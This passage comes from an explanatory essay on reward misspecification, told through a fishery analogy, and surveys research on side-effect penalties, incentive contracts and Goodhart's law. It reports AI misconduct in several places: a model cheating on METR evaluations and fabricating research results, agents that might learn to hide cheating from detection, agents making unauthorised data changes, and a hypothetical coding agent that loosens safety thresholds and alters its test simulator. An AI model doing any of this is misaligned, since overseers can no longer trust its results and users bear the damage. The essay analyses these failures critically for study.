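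METR usually counts cheating as failure. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* notes that this puts Sol roughly level with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos. The higher estimates would put it far ahead of both, but they are also weak because there is little evidence about what a model can do on tasks that would take a person 16 hours or more. Only five of METR's 228 tasks are that long, according to The Decoder.

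METR does not consider any of the three numbers a robust measurement. It concluded from the long-term trend and other test results that OpenAI shared that Sol was not significantly more capable than the best existing models. (OpenAI had the right to review and approve METR's post, but METR says the review did not change its conclusions.) If METR's conclusion is right, capability alone cannot explain why Sol cheated more than competing models. METR thinks the wording of the prompts and tasks can also affect the rate of cheating.

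There is some evidence of the same behaviour outside METR's tests. *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol sets a coding record* (Buntz, 2026) reports that OpenAI acknowledges in its own documentation that the model has cheated on tasks and fabricated research results. In August a developer wrote in *Sol loves to cheat* (jumploops, 2026) that his automated system had reached 94% on a set of command-line tasks before he discovered that the model had begun to cheat, though this is only one person's account. Later in the year, METR's Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warned in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the capabilities relevant to AI research were also getting harder to measure.

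A false test score is easier to fix than a depleted fishery. METR could in principle close the loopholes and rerun the tasks, and it would lose only time and money. But it can do this only if it notices the cheating. METR found it reassuring that Sol's misbehaviour was fairly overt, because this suggested that OpenAI could detect worse misbehaviour. It would be more worried by a future model that showed much less misbehaviour, because that model might have learned to avoid detection. The detected rate of cheating is itself a proxy, and a developer who trained a model to lower it could end up with a model that cheats as often and hides it better.

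## Pricing or protecting what the objective omits

The owner of the fishing company could charge the manager for reducing the fish stock or forbid him to reduce it. If she can't list everything she wants to keep, she might need a way for him to work out the rest himself, and most research on that problem concerns machines.

### Charging for depletion

The owner can penalize depletion by adding the term from the earlier formula, λ × change in stock, to the manager's reward. If fishing costs nothing and the manager looks only one year ahead, each extra tonne he lands then adds 1 − λ to his reward. With λ at 0.5, 50 extra tonnes add 25 to his reward instead of 50, so he still lands as much as his boats can carry.

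Even under a longer contract, any price λ below 1 leaves him a reason to overfish at the end. Over seven years at 150 tonnes a year, he lands 1,050 tonnes and reduces the stock by 469. With λ at 0.5, his reward is about 816, compared with 700 for landing 100 tonnes a year. With λ at 0.8, the heavy fishing earns him only about 675, but he can earn 710 by landing 100 tonnes a year for six years and 150 in the seventh.

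At any price above 1, a manager who looks only one year ahead lands nothing. So when fishing is free, the price works like a switch, and a small error in setting it has a very large effect.

Fishing costs make the response more gradual. In the earlier example, a tonne sells for 1 and costs 200/*S* to catch, so the manager stops when 200/*S* + λ reaches 1. Without a charge, he stops when the stock falls to 200 tonnes, and with λ at 0.5 he stops at 400. With λ at two thirds he stops at 600, the best stock for an owner with a discount rate of zero. A government could get the same result from a short-sighted fleet by charging a fee of two thirds for every tonne landed. It would need to weigh the catch but not measure the change in the stock.

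### A fee or a catch limit

Regulators can also limit the catch directly. According to the economist Berglann, this is the most common way to regulate fisheries, although economists often prefer prices.

In 1974, Weitzman compared the two approaches in general terms, for a regulator who has to set a price or a quantity before knowing what compliance will cost the producers. Under a price, producers adjust to their actual costs, but the regulator can't be sure how much they will produce. A limit makes the quantity certain, but may turn out to be far too strict or too lax for those costs. The better choice depends on which error does more harm. If each further unit does much more damage than the last, the regulator should fix the quantity. If the damage per unit hardly changes but the producers' costs rise steeply, a price is better. A price performs so badly when fishing is free because costs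 don't rise at all.

A catch limit fixes only the number of fish taken out, but what matters is the number left in the sea. A limit may therefore not be better for a stock that collapses below 400 tonnes, even though the argument above would favour one because the damage jumps at that point. Weitzman (2002), in *Landing Fees vs Harvest Quotas with Uncertain Fish Stocks*, considered a regulator who must set a fee or a limit before knowing how many young fish will join the stock. Berglann describes the result as a proof that fees are better when stock estimates are inaccurate.

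In the fishery with costs, suppose the regulator expects 696 tonnes at the start of the season and wants 600 to remain. It can set either a catch limit of 96 tonnes or a fee of two thirds, and the boats then fish for as long as fishing is profitable.

| Actual stock at start | Stock left under the limit | Stock left under the fee |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 404 | 500 |
| 696 | 600 | 600 |
| 800 | 704 | 600 |

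The crews don't need to know the size of the stock either. They notice that fish are hard to find, and at 500 tonnes it isn't worth leaving port. Under the limit, the fleet takes its 96 tonnes regardless and comes within 4 tonnes of the threshold.

The fee's advantage disappears if something other than the stock changes the crews' profits. If the price of fish rises from 1 to 1.3, crews paying the fee of two thirds keep fishing until the stock falls to about 316 tonnes, while the limit still allows a catch of only 96 tonnes. Hannesson and Kennedy (2005), in *Landing Fees versus Fish Quotas*, simulated a fishery with logistic growth and random disturbances, and compared the yearly profit under each instrument. Fees did better when stock estimates were imprecise, as Weitzman had argued, but limits could do better when fish prices or the availability of fish to the boats were uncertain.

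Hyperstability also weakens the case for fees, because the cost of catching a tonne rises slowly as the stock falls. Suppose the regulator sets the fee at 0.6 instead of two thirds. If catching a tonne costs 200/*S*, the crews stop fishing when the stock falls to 500 tonnes instead of 600. If the catch rate is instead proportional to the stock to the power of 0.3, and the cost at 600 tonnes is unchanged, they stop at about 327 tonnes. For a species like the northern cod, which crowded together as it declined, a fee would therefore have to be set very accurately.

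To set a fee, the regulator needs to know what a fish left in the sea is worth, what a landed fish sells for and how fishing costs vary with the size of the stock. To set a limit, it needs to know how many fish there are and how fast they grow. Both depend on honest records of landings.

One objection to pricing is that nobody can price a stock they can't measure. The fee on landings partly answers this because the crews' costs rise as fish become scarce, which gives some indication of the stock's size. But this works only when scarcity makes the measured return more expensive to produce. It doesn't protect the seabirds, which can disappear without costing the crews anything. Evidence that users' trust in an assistant has declined might come years too late. A company could survey its users and reward the assistant for any rise in reported trust, but reported trust is another proxy, and flattery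 seems to raise it.

### Holding the rest of the world fixed

A constraint avoids the need for a price on each omitted thing. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell consider an agent that may change the attributes in its proxy but must keep every omitted attribute at its starting level. Their Proposition 2 uses the proxy

proxy(*counted attributes*) = *U*(*counted attributes*, *omitted attributes at their starting levels*)

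where *U* is true utility. As long as the omitted attributes stay at those levels, the two sides are the same number by definition, so every gain in the proxy is an equal gain in true utility. Overoptimisation can't happen.

On the recommendation site, diversity and well-being both start at 6. Holding them there uses 72 of the 100 units that the constraint allows and leaves 28 for revenue and engagement quality, which can each rise from 2 to about 3.74. True utility then rises from 16 to about 19.5, out of a possible 20. When diversity and well-being were not held at 6, optimizing the same proxy lowered true utility to 14.1.

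The site does well partly because its starting state used only 80 of the 100 units. If diversity and well-being had started at about 6.8, the site would have used all 100 from the start, and the agent could not have improved anything. The designers would have been better off giving up some diversity for revenue, but the constraint forbids that trade. Proposition 2 therefore guarantees that the agent does no harm by the principal's standard, though the benefit may be small or zero. The proposition also assumes that the designers know how to weigh the attributes they do count.

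Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell acknowledge a larger difficulty, that the agent has to leave alone many attributes nobody has listed. If the designers could list them, they could presumably have put many of them in the proxy.

Keeping an omitted dependency at its current level can also be the wrong aim. A fleet that must keep a fish stock at its starting size can land the maximum sustainable yield of 100 tonnes a year if the stock starts at 500 tonnes. But if the stock starts at 1,000 tonnes, where it doesn't grow, the fleet can never land anything. If it starts at 200 tonnes, the fleet can land 64 tonnes a year, but the stock never recovers.

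### What counts as unchanged

A depleted fish stock of 300 tonnes would grow to 384 in a year if everyone left it alone. An agent told to keep the sea as it found it would have to catch those 84 tonnes, while one told not to affect the sea would have to let the stock grow. Any rule against side effects therefore has to specify a baseline, the state to which the present one is compared.

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, tested three baselines. All of them enter the agent's reward in the same way:

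reward = task reward − *w* × distance from the baseline

where *w* sets how much the penalty matters. A penalty is more flexible than a ban. An agent that has to make an omelette must break eggs, and the reward for the omelette can outweigh the penalty for the eggs, whereas the few seconds it would save by knocking over a vase would not outweigh the penalty for the vase.

Relative reachability measures how far the present state is from the baseline by comparing how easily the agent could reach each possible state of the world from the two. Reachability is 1 for the state the agent is already in, falls with the number of steps needed, and is 0 if the agent can never get there. The penalty is the average loss of reachability over all states, with gains counted as zero. If the agent could reach every state from the baseline and breaking a vase puts half of them permanently out of reach, the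 penalty is 0.5 when travel time is ignored. Breaking a second vase raises it further. A simpler penalty based only on whether the agent can return to the baseline is the same for one broken vase as for a hundred.

The experiments used gridworlds, which are tiny simulated worlds made of squares. In one, an agent taking the shortest route to the goal would push a box into a corner and never be able to retrieve it. On a scale from 0 for this unsafe behaviour to 1 for the best possible behaviour, agents with no penalty or with the simpler rule scored 0, while agents with relative reachability scored close to 1.

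The choice of baseline for the penalty mattered in environments that change even when the agent does nothing. In one, a conveyor belt carried a dish of sushi to a hungry person. An agent whose penalty compared the present with the starting state took the dish off the belt, because eating the sushi would be irreversible. It scored 0, while an agent with no penalty scored 0.8.

Comparing the present with what would have happened if the agent had never acted solves this problem but creates another. When the task was to rescue a vase from a belt, some agents took the vase off, collected the reward and then put it back to break, because it would have broken without them. Krakovna and colleagues therefore favour a stepwise baseline, which compares each action with doing nothing at that moment. To catch delayed effects, such as a vase that breaks two steps after the agent puts it on a belt, they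 also compare how the world would develop after the action with how it would develop after doing nothing.

In the fishery, a stepwise baseline would penalise this year's catch relative to not fishing this year. It would let a depleted stock recover, but the next baseline would include past overfishing, so the manager would not have to repair the damage.

The penalty's effect also depends on whether it counts recovery time. If it counts only permanent losses, a manager could catch 150 tonnes a year for seven years with almost no penalty, because the remaining 31 tonnes could still grow back. This would protect the stock from extinction but not from depletion. If the penalty does count recovery time, fishing the stock down to 31 tonnes would incur a penalty, because the stock would take years to recover.

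Doing nothing is not always harmless. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of a car on a winding road, which will crash if the driver does nothing. Spilling coffee in the car is no loss compared with a crash, so the agent could spill it without penalty.

### Preserving the ability to pursue other goals

Relative reachability requires a comparison between every pair of states, which is feasible only in very small worlds. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, proposed measuring the agent's ability to achieve a set of other goals instead. They call this attainable utility preservation. The reward for an action *a* is

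task reward − *w* × Σ|*Q*ᵢ(*a*) − *Q*ᵢ(nothing)| / Σ*Q*ᵢ(nothing)

where *Q*ᵢ is the most the agent could still achieve of goal *i* after acting or after doing nothing. Suppose the goals are a clean factory floor and a supply of widgets, and after doing nothing the robot could score 10 on each. If it breaks the widget machine, it can still score 10 on the floor but only 2 on widgets. The total change is 8 out of 20, so the penalty is 0.4 × *w*.

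The goals don't have to resemble what the designers want. Turner and colleagues generated theirs at random, and in one test as few as five were enough to prevent side effects. Their explanation is that the ability to achieve one goal tends to go with the ability to achieve others. A broken machine or an injured worker interferes with many goals, probably including the one the designers should have specified.

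Turner and colleagues tested attainable utility preservation in five gridworlds. In each, the agent had to avoid one behaviour: wedging a crate in a corner, bumping into a person, disabling its own off-switch, returning a rescued vase to its belt, or stopping a pallet that was on its way to someone. Attainable utility preservation passed all five tests, relative reachability passed three and a standard learning agent passed two. The version that passed all five had a perfect model of its world and planned nine steps ahead. Turner and colleagues expect that relative reachability would also have passed every test if it had used their stepwise baseline and penalised gains as well as losses. The result is therefore better evidence for those design choices than for replacing states with goals.

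Some penalties cover gains as well as losses in an agent's ability to achieve other goals. An agent that avoids being switched off becomes better able to achieve almost any goal, so a penalty on losses alone would not discourage it from doing so. But penalising gains also discourages improvements. An agent that rebuilt a fish stock would incur a penalty for making many other goals easier to achieve.

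### Penalties that block repairs

Even a penalty on losses can prevent an agent from maintaining its environment. Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2019), in *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World*, tested this with a toy train that stops after ten steps unless someone puts in a new battery. People wanted the train to keep running, but the agent was rewarded only for reaching a door. Nothing replenished the supply of batteries, so using one was irreversible. An agent with a relative reachability penalty and an agent penalised for any departure from the starting state both avoided using the battery and let the train stop.

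Maintenance is often like this, since it uses up money or materials to keep something else going. A coding agent penalized for the number of lines it edits would have the same difficulty. Copying the sales-tax calculation into a new file leaves the existing code alone, while moving it into one shared function means editing every part of the program that uses it. The penalty would therefore encourage duplication that makes later work harder. A measure of how easily programmers could make later changes would be better, but someone would have to design and test it.

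### Side effects of language-model agents

Language-model agents have made the problem more practical, because they can delete files, send messages and change shared records. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) tested 11 models on 201 tasks and checked whether they changed stored data in ways the user had not authorised. They did so in 15.2% of all runs and in 12.8% of the runs that achieved the user's goal. Measuring task success alone would have missed the damage in those successful runs. *VeriHarm-Bench* (2026) calls this combination "harmful success" and points out that it may reassure users that nothing went wrong.

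These tests count any change the user did not ask for as damage, however small, instead of measuring distance from a baseline. Even a large change is allowed if the user asked for it. This avoids the problems in the omelette and battery examples, but somebody has to write down what is permitted for each task.

*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) also adapts penalties to these agents, replacing the random goals of attainable utility preservation with scores from smaller language models. The penalty is the total difference between their scores for a proposed action and for a safe default, and its weight rises after each violation and falls after each safe action. In a text-based adventure game, the penalty reduced the rate of avoidable ethical violations from 21.5% to 12.7%, while the average reward hardly changed (54.0 without the penalty and 55.5 with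 it). A stricter setting reduced violations to 6.2% but also cut the reward to 39.5. The method requires a default action known to be safe and some way to observe each violation. When a stock declines slowly, the violation may not be visible until long after the action.

*The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026) found a similar trade-off among agents that do one another favours, some of which harm a team that isn't present. An explicit penalty on side effects reduced the rate of harm among favours designed as traps from 43.9% to 24.1%, but the share of all favours granted also fell from 77.5% to 70.5%. The researchers also tried an automatic check that alerted agents when their changes had caused errors elsewhere. The results suggest that this feedback can help agents choose safer ways to do a favour instead of refusing it. For a codebase, this seems more promising than a general penalty on change,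 at least for damage the checks can detect.

Other researchers look at whether an agent can undo each action. *POLAR* (2026) scores an agent's tool calls before they run and blocks those that score too low. A call with an exact inverse scores highest, one that the agent can only partly compensate for scores lower, and one that irreversibly uses something up scores zero. *Can You Undo It?* (2026), which cites relative reachability as a precedent, proposes a registry of declared classes so that software can sort calls without a language model, though people still have to use judgement when they write the entries. Many tools already carry labels such as "read-only" or "destructive" under the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting models to tools. However, *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) notes that the specification treats these labels as advisory.

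Checking actions one at a time works much better for sudden losses, such as a deleted database, than for gradual ones. A programmer can easily undo any one copied function, and a fish stock can replace any one tonne of catch. Gradual damage comes from hundreds of such actions, each of which would pass the check.

### Reading preferences from the present state

Shah and colleagues try to distinguish the changes people would mind from those they wouldn't. They observe that people have usually been acting in a place before a robot arrives, so its present condition is evidence of what those people want. In their main example, Alice asks a robot to go to a purple door and forgets to mention the vase on the way. The vase is intact although Alice has been walking around the room, which suggests that she took care not to break it.

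Suppose Alice has crossed the room five times, each time choosing between two equally good paths, one of which went through the vase. If she didn't care about the vase, it would have had only a 1 in 32 chance of surviving. If she did care, it would almost certainly have survived. The algorithm simulates possible pasts to look for the preferences that make the present state most likely, then adds them to the reward that Alice specified. It infers little about whether she liked walking on the carpet, which would look the same either way.

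In the train task, one battery was gone and the train was still running. The algorithm inferred from this that Alice wanted the train to run, and the robot put in the remaining battery. The algorithm also wrongly inferred that she disliked batteries, because it could hardly distinguish disliking batteries from liking working trains.

The method fails when Alice had no opportunity to do damage. In another room, the vase stood far from her route but directly on the robot's. The intact vase gave no evidence about her preferences, so the robot broke it. When the algorithm wasn't given Alice's starting point and considered every possibility, the robot avoided the vase, because some starting points would have led her past it.

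Shah and colleagues mention a related limit that matters more for natural resources. People want oxygen in the atmosphere, but their actions didn't put it there, so the algorithm would not infer that they want it. The same is true of fish in an unfished sea and seabirds on a remote cliff. Many of the things an objective depends on but omits existed long before anyone had a reason to protect them, so their survival is poor evidence that anyone chose to protect them.

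The original algorithm also requires a model of how the world works and a list of features that might matter, and it has to search every possible past. *Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past* (Lindner, Shah and colleagues, 2021) replaced the exhaustive search with learned models that simulate human actions backwards. In simulated robotics tasks, the system could reproduce a skill from a single state produced by someone performing it perfectly. The learned models make the approach usable in larger worlds, but real places are rarely the result of perfect performance.

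The present state also reflects what people neglected to do, which the algorithm can mistake for what they wanted. If it assumes that Alice has had plenty of time to pick apples and finds only two in her basket, it infers that she doesn't much want apples. But she may have been ill, or not have known they were ripe. A programmer may likewise have left four copies of a tax calculation in place only because of a deadline.

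When several people are involved, the inference can be wrong even if they all have perfect foresight. Under open access, the crews in the earlier example fish the stock down to 200 tonnes, although they might all prefer a larger stock. An algorithm that treats their combined behaviour as one person's choice would infer that nobody values the missing fish, and would then help keep the stock at that level. Shah and colleagues suggest that a robot could instead tell Alice when the inferred preferences conflict with her instructions and ask what she wants. In the fishery there might be no conflict to report, since the depleted stock and the instruction to catch fish come from the same incentive. Someone would have to consult older records or survey an unfished area to learn that the water could support 1,000 tonnes.

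## Weaker incentives, limited optimisation and revised proxies

The owner may be unable to put a price on what the catch figure omits, or to list what the manager must leave alone. She can still measure him by the catch and change how much he earns per tonne, how far he goes to increase the catch, or what his contract counts from year to year.

### A skipper who also looks after the boat

Employers often pay fixed wages even when they could easily measure a worker's output. In the usual theory, bonuses motivate workers but expose them to bad luck, so a firm should offer smaller bonuses when output depends heavily on chance. In *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses*, Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) found it puzzling that so many contracts offer none. Their explanation is that most jobs involve several tasks, and a bonus for one draws effort away from the others.

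In their model, a worker might divide his effort between output, which the employer can measure, and care of a machine, which she can't. Suppose the worker is the skipper of a fishing boat and the machine is its engine. An hour of fishing brings in $50 worth of fish. The first hour of maintenance each day prevents $120 of wear, the second prevents $80, and any more prevents none. The skipper is content to work eight hours a day, but he would want at least $30 each for a ninth and tenth hour, and $60 for an eleventh.

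On fixed pay, the skipper doesn't care how he divides the eight hours, so he does what the owner asks. Even a tiny bonus on the catch gives him a reason to spend all eight hours fishing. A bonus of $40 for each hour's catch also leads him to work ten hours. The last column below shows the total available for the owner and skipper to share.

| Arrangement | Hours fishing | Hours of maintenance | Catch | Wear | Cost of long hours | Total |
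|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed pay | 6 | 2 | $300 | $0 | $0 | $300 |
| Tiny bonus | 8 | 0 | $400 | $200 | $0 | $200 |
| $40 bonus | 10 | 0 | $500 | $200 | $60 | $240 |
| Skipper owns the boat and sells the catch | 8 | 2 | $400 | $0 | $60 | $340 |

Both bonuses raise the catch but leave less to share than fixed pay does. If the skipper owns the boat, he pays for the wear himself, so he maintains the engine without anyone measuring its condition. But he also bears all the risk of poor catches and breakdowns. If he would pay more than $40 a day to avoid that risk, fixed pay is still better.

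Ownership and strong incentives for output work best together. If the skipper owned the boat but earned a fixed wage for fishing, he would gain nothing from another hour at sea, so he would spend that hour on the engine even if the work prevented only a dollar of wear.

More generally, when an employer can measure only one of two tasks, the best bonus in the model is

(value of extra output − value of the care it displaces) / (1 + an allowance for risk)

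An hour of fishing that replaces the second hour of maintenance adds $50 and loses $80, so the top line is negative and the owner should offer no bonus. But if the skipper can maintain the engine in harbour on days when he couldn't fish anyway, fishing doesn't reduce maintenance and a bonus makes sense. The case for fixed pay also depends on the skipper being willing to do a decent day's work without a bonus, since otherwise he might do neither task.

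The proxy omits the engine, although later catches depend on it. Ownership protects the engine because a boat in good condition catches more fish and sells for more. Owning a whole fishery would similarly protect the fish stock, within limits set by the owner's discount rate. Ownership doesn't protect the seabirds, because nobody can sell them. Fixed pay helps them, because a skipper who earns nothing extra from an hour of fishing loses no income by spending that hour setting up lines that scare the birds away from the nets.

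### Distortion as an angle

*Distortion and Risk in Optimal Incentive Contracts* (Baker, 2002) describes a performance measure by two numbers, risk and distortion. Risk is how much the measure varies for reasons outside the worker's control. Distortion is how far the mix of efforts the measure rewards differs from the mix the employer values, and can be expressed as an angle.

To see how this works, suppose now that effort on one task doesn't make the other harder, and that

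value to the owner = 3 × fishing effort + 4 × maintenance effort

cost to the skipper = ½ × (fishing effort² + maintenance effort²)

If the owner could pay for the value itself, the skipper would choose 3 units of fishing and 4 of maintenance. These are worth 25 and cost him 12.5, a gain of 12.5. If she can pay only for fishing, at a rate of *b* per unit, he chooses *b* units of fishing and no maintenance. The gain is then 3*b* − *b*²/2, which is greatest, at 4.5, when *b* is 3, falls to zero when *b* is 6, and becomes a loss above that. The measure is therefore useful as long as the bonus is moderate.

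On a graph with fishing on one axis and maintenance on the other, the owner's values point in the direction (3, 4) and her payments point in the direction (1, 0), about 53° apart. If the measure involves no risk, the best bonus achieves 36% of the possible gain, which is the square of the cosine of this angle. At 90° a bonus achieves nothing, and beyond 90° any bonus does harm.

A cruder measure that counts both tasks equally points in the direction (1, 1), about 8° from what the owner values. With the best bonus, it achieves 98% of the possible gain. A rough inspection of the engine could therefore be worth more than a perfectly accurate catch figure. But if the inspector's verdict is mostly luck, the skipper will want compensation for the risk of depending on it, which can make the catch figure the better choice.

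The angle also explains why a school system may collect test scores but not pay teachers for them. The scores may be accurate with or without a bonus, but a bonus gives teachers a reason to neglect work that doesn't raise scores.

### Stopping before the true reward falls

*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues, 2024) tests a similar angle in simulations. It describes an agent's behaviour by how often the agent takes each action in each situation. As in Skalse and colleagues' theorem, expected reward is a weighted sum of these frequencies, so the proxy and the true reward each define a direction, with an angle between them.

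If the angle is below 90° and the agent starts with room to adjust in every direction, its first improvements to the proxy also raise the true reward. But the agent can't take any action more than 100% of the time. When it reaches such a limit, it has to turn and follow the boundary in whichever direction still raises the proxy. That turn may lower the true reward, and so may any later one.

Karwowski and colleagues ran experiments in small simulated worlds, including grids, trees and randomly generated environments. They drew two rewards at random, treated one as the true reward, and blended it with the other in different proportions to make proxies at different angles to the true reward. The true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of 30,400 data points. A fall was less likely when the angle was small. Because the rewards were random, the percentage is weak evidence of how often proxies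 that people design will fail.

They also derived a rule for when to stop. It requires an upper limit θ on the angle between the proxy and the true reward. The agent stops when

proxy gain per unit of change in behaviour < sin θ × gain from moving straight in the proxy's direction

Suppose θ is 30°, so sin θ is 0.5. If the boundary forces the agent to move at 50° to the proxy's direction, it makes 64% of the full gain and may continue. Its movement is at most 80° from the true reward, so the true reward can't fall. At 70° it makes only 34% of the full gain and has to stop, because its movement could be 100° from the true reward.

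The rule prevented a fall in true reward in every experiment, but it also reduced reward by between 10% and 44% on average, depending on the size and type of environment. This loss occurs because the agent stops as soon as any of the possible true rewards within the limit could fall, even though most of them would still rise. The loss was smaller when θ was small.

Setting θ too high makes the agent stop earlier than necessary, while setting it too low removes the guarantee and can lead to a result as bad as with no rule. Karwowski and colleagues suggest estimating the angle from the amount of data behind a learned reward, or from expert judgements of the true reward. Expert judgements may be expensive, but designers need only enough to estimate one angle.

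Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, are much less hopeful. They argue that developers of general-purpose AI can't express their intentions exactly, and that training doesn't produce a model that perfectly satisfies even the objective they write down. They want a principled limit on optimisation because, in their view, nobody can tell in advance when the resulting gap will become harmful. If they are right about that, nobody knows where to put the limit either, and it could be far below the harmful point or already past it. A trustworthy upper bound on the angle would help, but it is hard to see how anyone would establish one for a system with so many uses.

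Stopping early also has a drawback, particularly for omitted dependencies, because an agent keeps acting after it stops improving its behaviour. If the manager settles on catching 150 tonnes a year and never looks for a way to catch more, the fish still run out in the eighth year. To avoid this, he would have to stop at a yearly catch that the stock could replace.

### Capable agents and fixed objectives

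Marklund and colleagues base their conclusion about catastrophe on a comparison of an agent's performance with two baselines. The higher baseline is the best expected result of behaviour chosen without knowledge of the world or of what the designer wants. For example, a humanoid robot with an untrained neural network will probably fall over and lie there, which is useless but does little harm. The lower baseline is the best expected result from an agent that understands the world and pursues a goal unrelated to the designer's. Performance is catastrophic if it falls below a chosen threshold between the two.

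Their first theorem says that a proxy can stay above the threshold only if

bits of information about the true objective ≥ *D* / attainability

Attainability is the highest chance a capable agent has of bringing about any one particular outcome if it tries. *D* measures the gap between the threshold and the lower baseline, plus an allowance for how much results vary around that baseline. With rewards between −1 and 1, a threshold of 0.5 and a lower baseline of 0.001 including the allowance, *D* is about 4 bits. If attainability is one in a million, the designer has to supply at least 4 million bits.

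That is only half a megabyte, so the theorem is alarming only if the numbers are far more extreme, as Marklund and colleagues argue they are in complex environments. For their coding agent, an outcome is the whole future record of requests, data and logs. Describing one safe outcome might take terabytes, and the designer might have to list millions or billions of them, because most would turn out to be unattainable.

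The result also depends on several assumptions:

- The objective scores only outcomes, and the designer fixes it before the agent learns about its environment.
- The agent knows the environment well and chooses whatever maximises the expected proxy reward.
- What the designer wants is unrelated to what the agent can bring about.
- Knowing how good one outcome is reveals nothing about any other.

The last assumption is the hardest to accept, since two futures that differ by one line in a log are almost equally good. A second theorem therefore groups equally good outcomes together, though knowing how good one group is still gives no information about another. Marklund and colleagues argue that this grouping hardly helps if similar outcomes tend to be attainable or unattainable together. But a group as broad as "the power grid keeps running" contains so many outcomes that a capable agent could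 nearly always reach one, and the required information would then be small. Marklund and colleagues could reply that such a group also includes futures in which the agent keeps the grid running by terrible means, so its members are not equally good. Much of the disagreement is therefore about how simply a designer can describe the good outcomes.

One example combines depletion with specification gaming. A utility company rewards its coding agent for keeping outages low and passing simulation tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns that happen when a sensor reading crosses a safety threshold, so the agent loosens the thresholds. It then modifies the simulator so that the code still passes. The drop in outages is real, but the agent achieves it by using up the safety margin that prevents a much larger blackout.

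Their third theorem, which they call "Goldilocks' Law", concerns an agent with limited capability. It chooses its behaviour to maximise

pressure × expected proxy reward − distance from the safe starting behaviour

The starting behaviour is a random choice among the policies that look best to someone with no information. If the optimisation pressure is low, the agent stays close to this behaviour. According to the theorem, however few bits of information the designer can supply, some combination of proxy and pressure does better than the starting behaviour. The theorem assumes that there are finitely many policies and outcomes, and that some of the starting policies may turn out better than others.

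The theorem does not show that every proxy works if the agent is weak enough, or how much optimisation pressure to apply. The guaranteed gain may also be tiny. Still, companies already use versions of this method when they train a language model to stay close to its original behaviour, or stop training early. Marklund and colleagues note that such limits also reduce what a system can achieve. They suggest that designers might do better by letting the system keep learning what people want instead of assuming a fixed objective.

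### Changing what the proxy counts

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell analyse a simple way of revising an objective. At regular intervals, the principal sees the state of the world and can give the agent a new proxy, keep the old one or switch the agent off. No proxy can count more than a fixed number of attributes.

Without further assumptions, this doesn't help. Under their Proposition 3, the best outcome the principal can guarantee is no gain, by switching the agent off immediately. In the worst case, the agent could destroy an enormous amount of diversity to add one cent to revenue before anyone could respond.

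They therefore assume that the agent is efficient, meaning that it never lowers an omitted attribute more than it needs to in order to raise one the proxy counts. The principal then has to choose which attributes to count. They base this choice on sensitivity, which is the extra true utility from a little more of an attribute divided by the extra resources it uses.

Under their Theorem 3, the proxy should count the attributes with the highest sensitivities and value them as the principal would with everything else at its present level. As long as the agent stays close enough to the present state, any gain in this proxy also raises true utility, because resources move from attributes where they add little to attributes where they add more. The theorem requires a clear gap in sensitivity between the counted and omitted attributes. It also assumes that each further increase in an attribute adds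 no more true utility than the last and uses no fewer resources.

In the recommendation example, true utility is the sum of the attributes and the resources used are the sum of their squares, so the sensitivity of an attribute at level *s* is 1/(2*s*). Revenue and engagement quality start at 2, with a sensitivity of 1/4, while diversity and well-being start at 6, with a sensitivity of 1/12. The designers were therefore right to count revenue and engagement quality. An efficient agent first uses the spare resources, which raises those two to about 3.74. Giving up 0.1 of diversity then frees enough resources to add about 0.16 to revenue. If the agent treats each pair evenly, all four attributes eventually reach 5, where true utility is at its maximum of 20. The proxy is right until that point, and the designers' mistake was to keep using it afterwards.

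The designers have to intervene in time. If the agent can change the site by at most half a unit a week and the designers check every two weeks, the site can change by up to one unit between checks. They need to be sure the proxy is still sound after a change of that size.

Even with perfect timing, following Theorem 3 doesn't always lead to the best state. Suppose the agent takes resources only from diversity and leaves well-being at 6. Revenue, engagement quality and diversity then all reach about 4.62, where true utility is 19.86. These three attributes are equally sensitive, but the proxy may count only two of them, so the theorem no longer guarantees that any choice will help.

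Proposition 5 avoids this problem by counting the most and least sensitive attributes and holding all the others fixed. Here the designers could count diversity and well-being. The agent would bring both to about 5.35, which raises true utility to 19.95, and the designers would then choose another pair. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that repeating this leads to the best state. But the agent must be efficient and able to leave every uncounted attribute alone, and they acknowledge that both requirements are hard to meet.

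Sensitivity is also a poor guide to an omitted dependency if the principal considers only the present. If an owner values fish only for the catch, one more fish left in the sea adds nothing to this year's utility, so its sensitivity is zero until she includes later years. The shadow price of a fish includes those years and is higher when fish are scarce, so an owner who revises the contract every year should charge more for depletion as the stock falls.

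### What the principal has to know

Neth objects that revising the proxy requires the same measurements that the principal lacked, which is why she needed a proxy in the first place. Any attribute might need to enter the proxy at some point, so she must be able to measure all of them. To calculate their sensitivities, she must also know how each one affects true utility. Proposition 5 requires even more, because the agent must hold constant attributes that may be impossible to observe.

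This is a serious objection to the theorems, but less so to revision in practice. People often use a proxy because measuring everything all the time would cost too much, even where it is possible. A fishing company can weigh its catch every day and survey the stock once a year. The designers of the recommendation site don't need exact sensitivities, only a reliable idea of which attributes would benefit most from more resources, and occasional user surveys might be enough to provide it. Neth himself accepts that changing the proxy over time can sometimes prevent harm. He also mentions using several proxies and requiring good results on all of them, although the set may still omit something that nobody can measure.

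He then considers a less demanding strategy, which he calls "chill optimization". The principal builds the best proxy she can, has the agent optimise it, and stops the agent when things get worse. She then looks for a better proxy and tries again. She only has to notice whether true utility is rising or falling, not measure it. The strategy doesn't guarantee an improvement, since things may get worse immediately, but she can limit the damage if she notices in time and the agent lets her switch it off.

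In the logistic fishery, recovery depends on how soon the owner notices the decline. If she surveys the stock after the first year of catching 150 tonnes and stops the fishing immediately, 450 tonnes remain and the stock is back above 500 after one year. If she acts two years later, 345 tonnes remain and recovery takes two years. If she waits for the yearly catch to fall, she stops the fishing at the end of the eighth year, by which time no fish are left.

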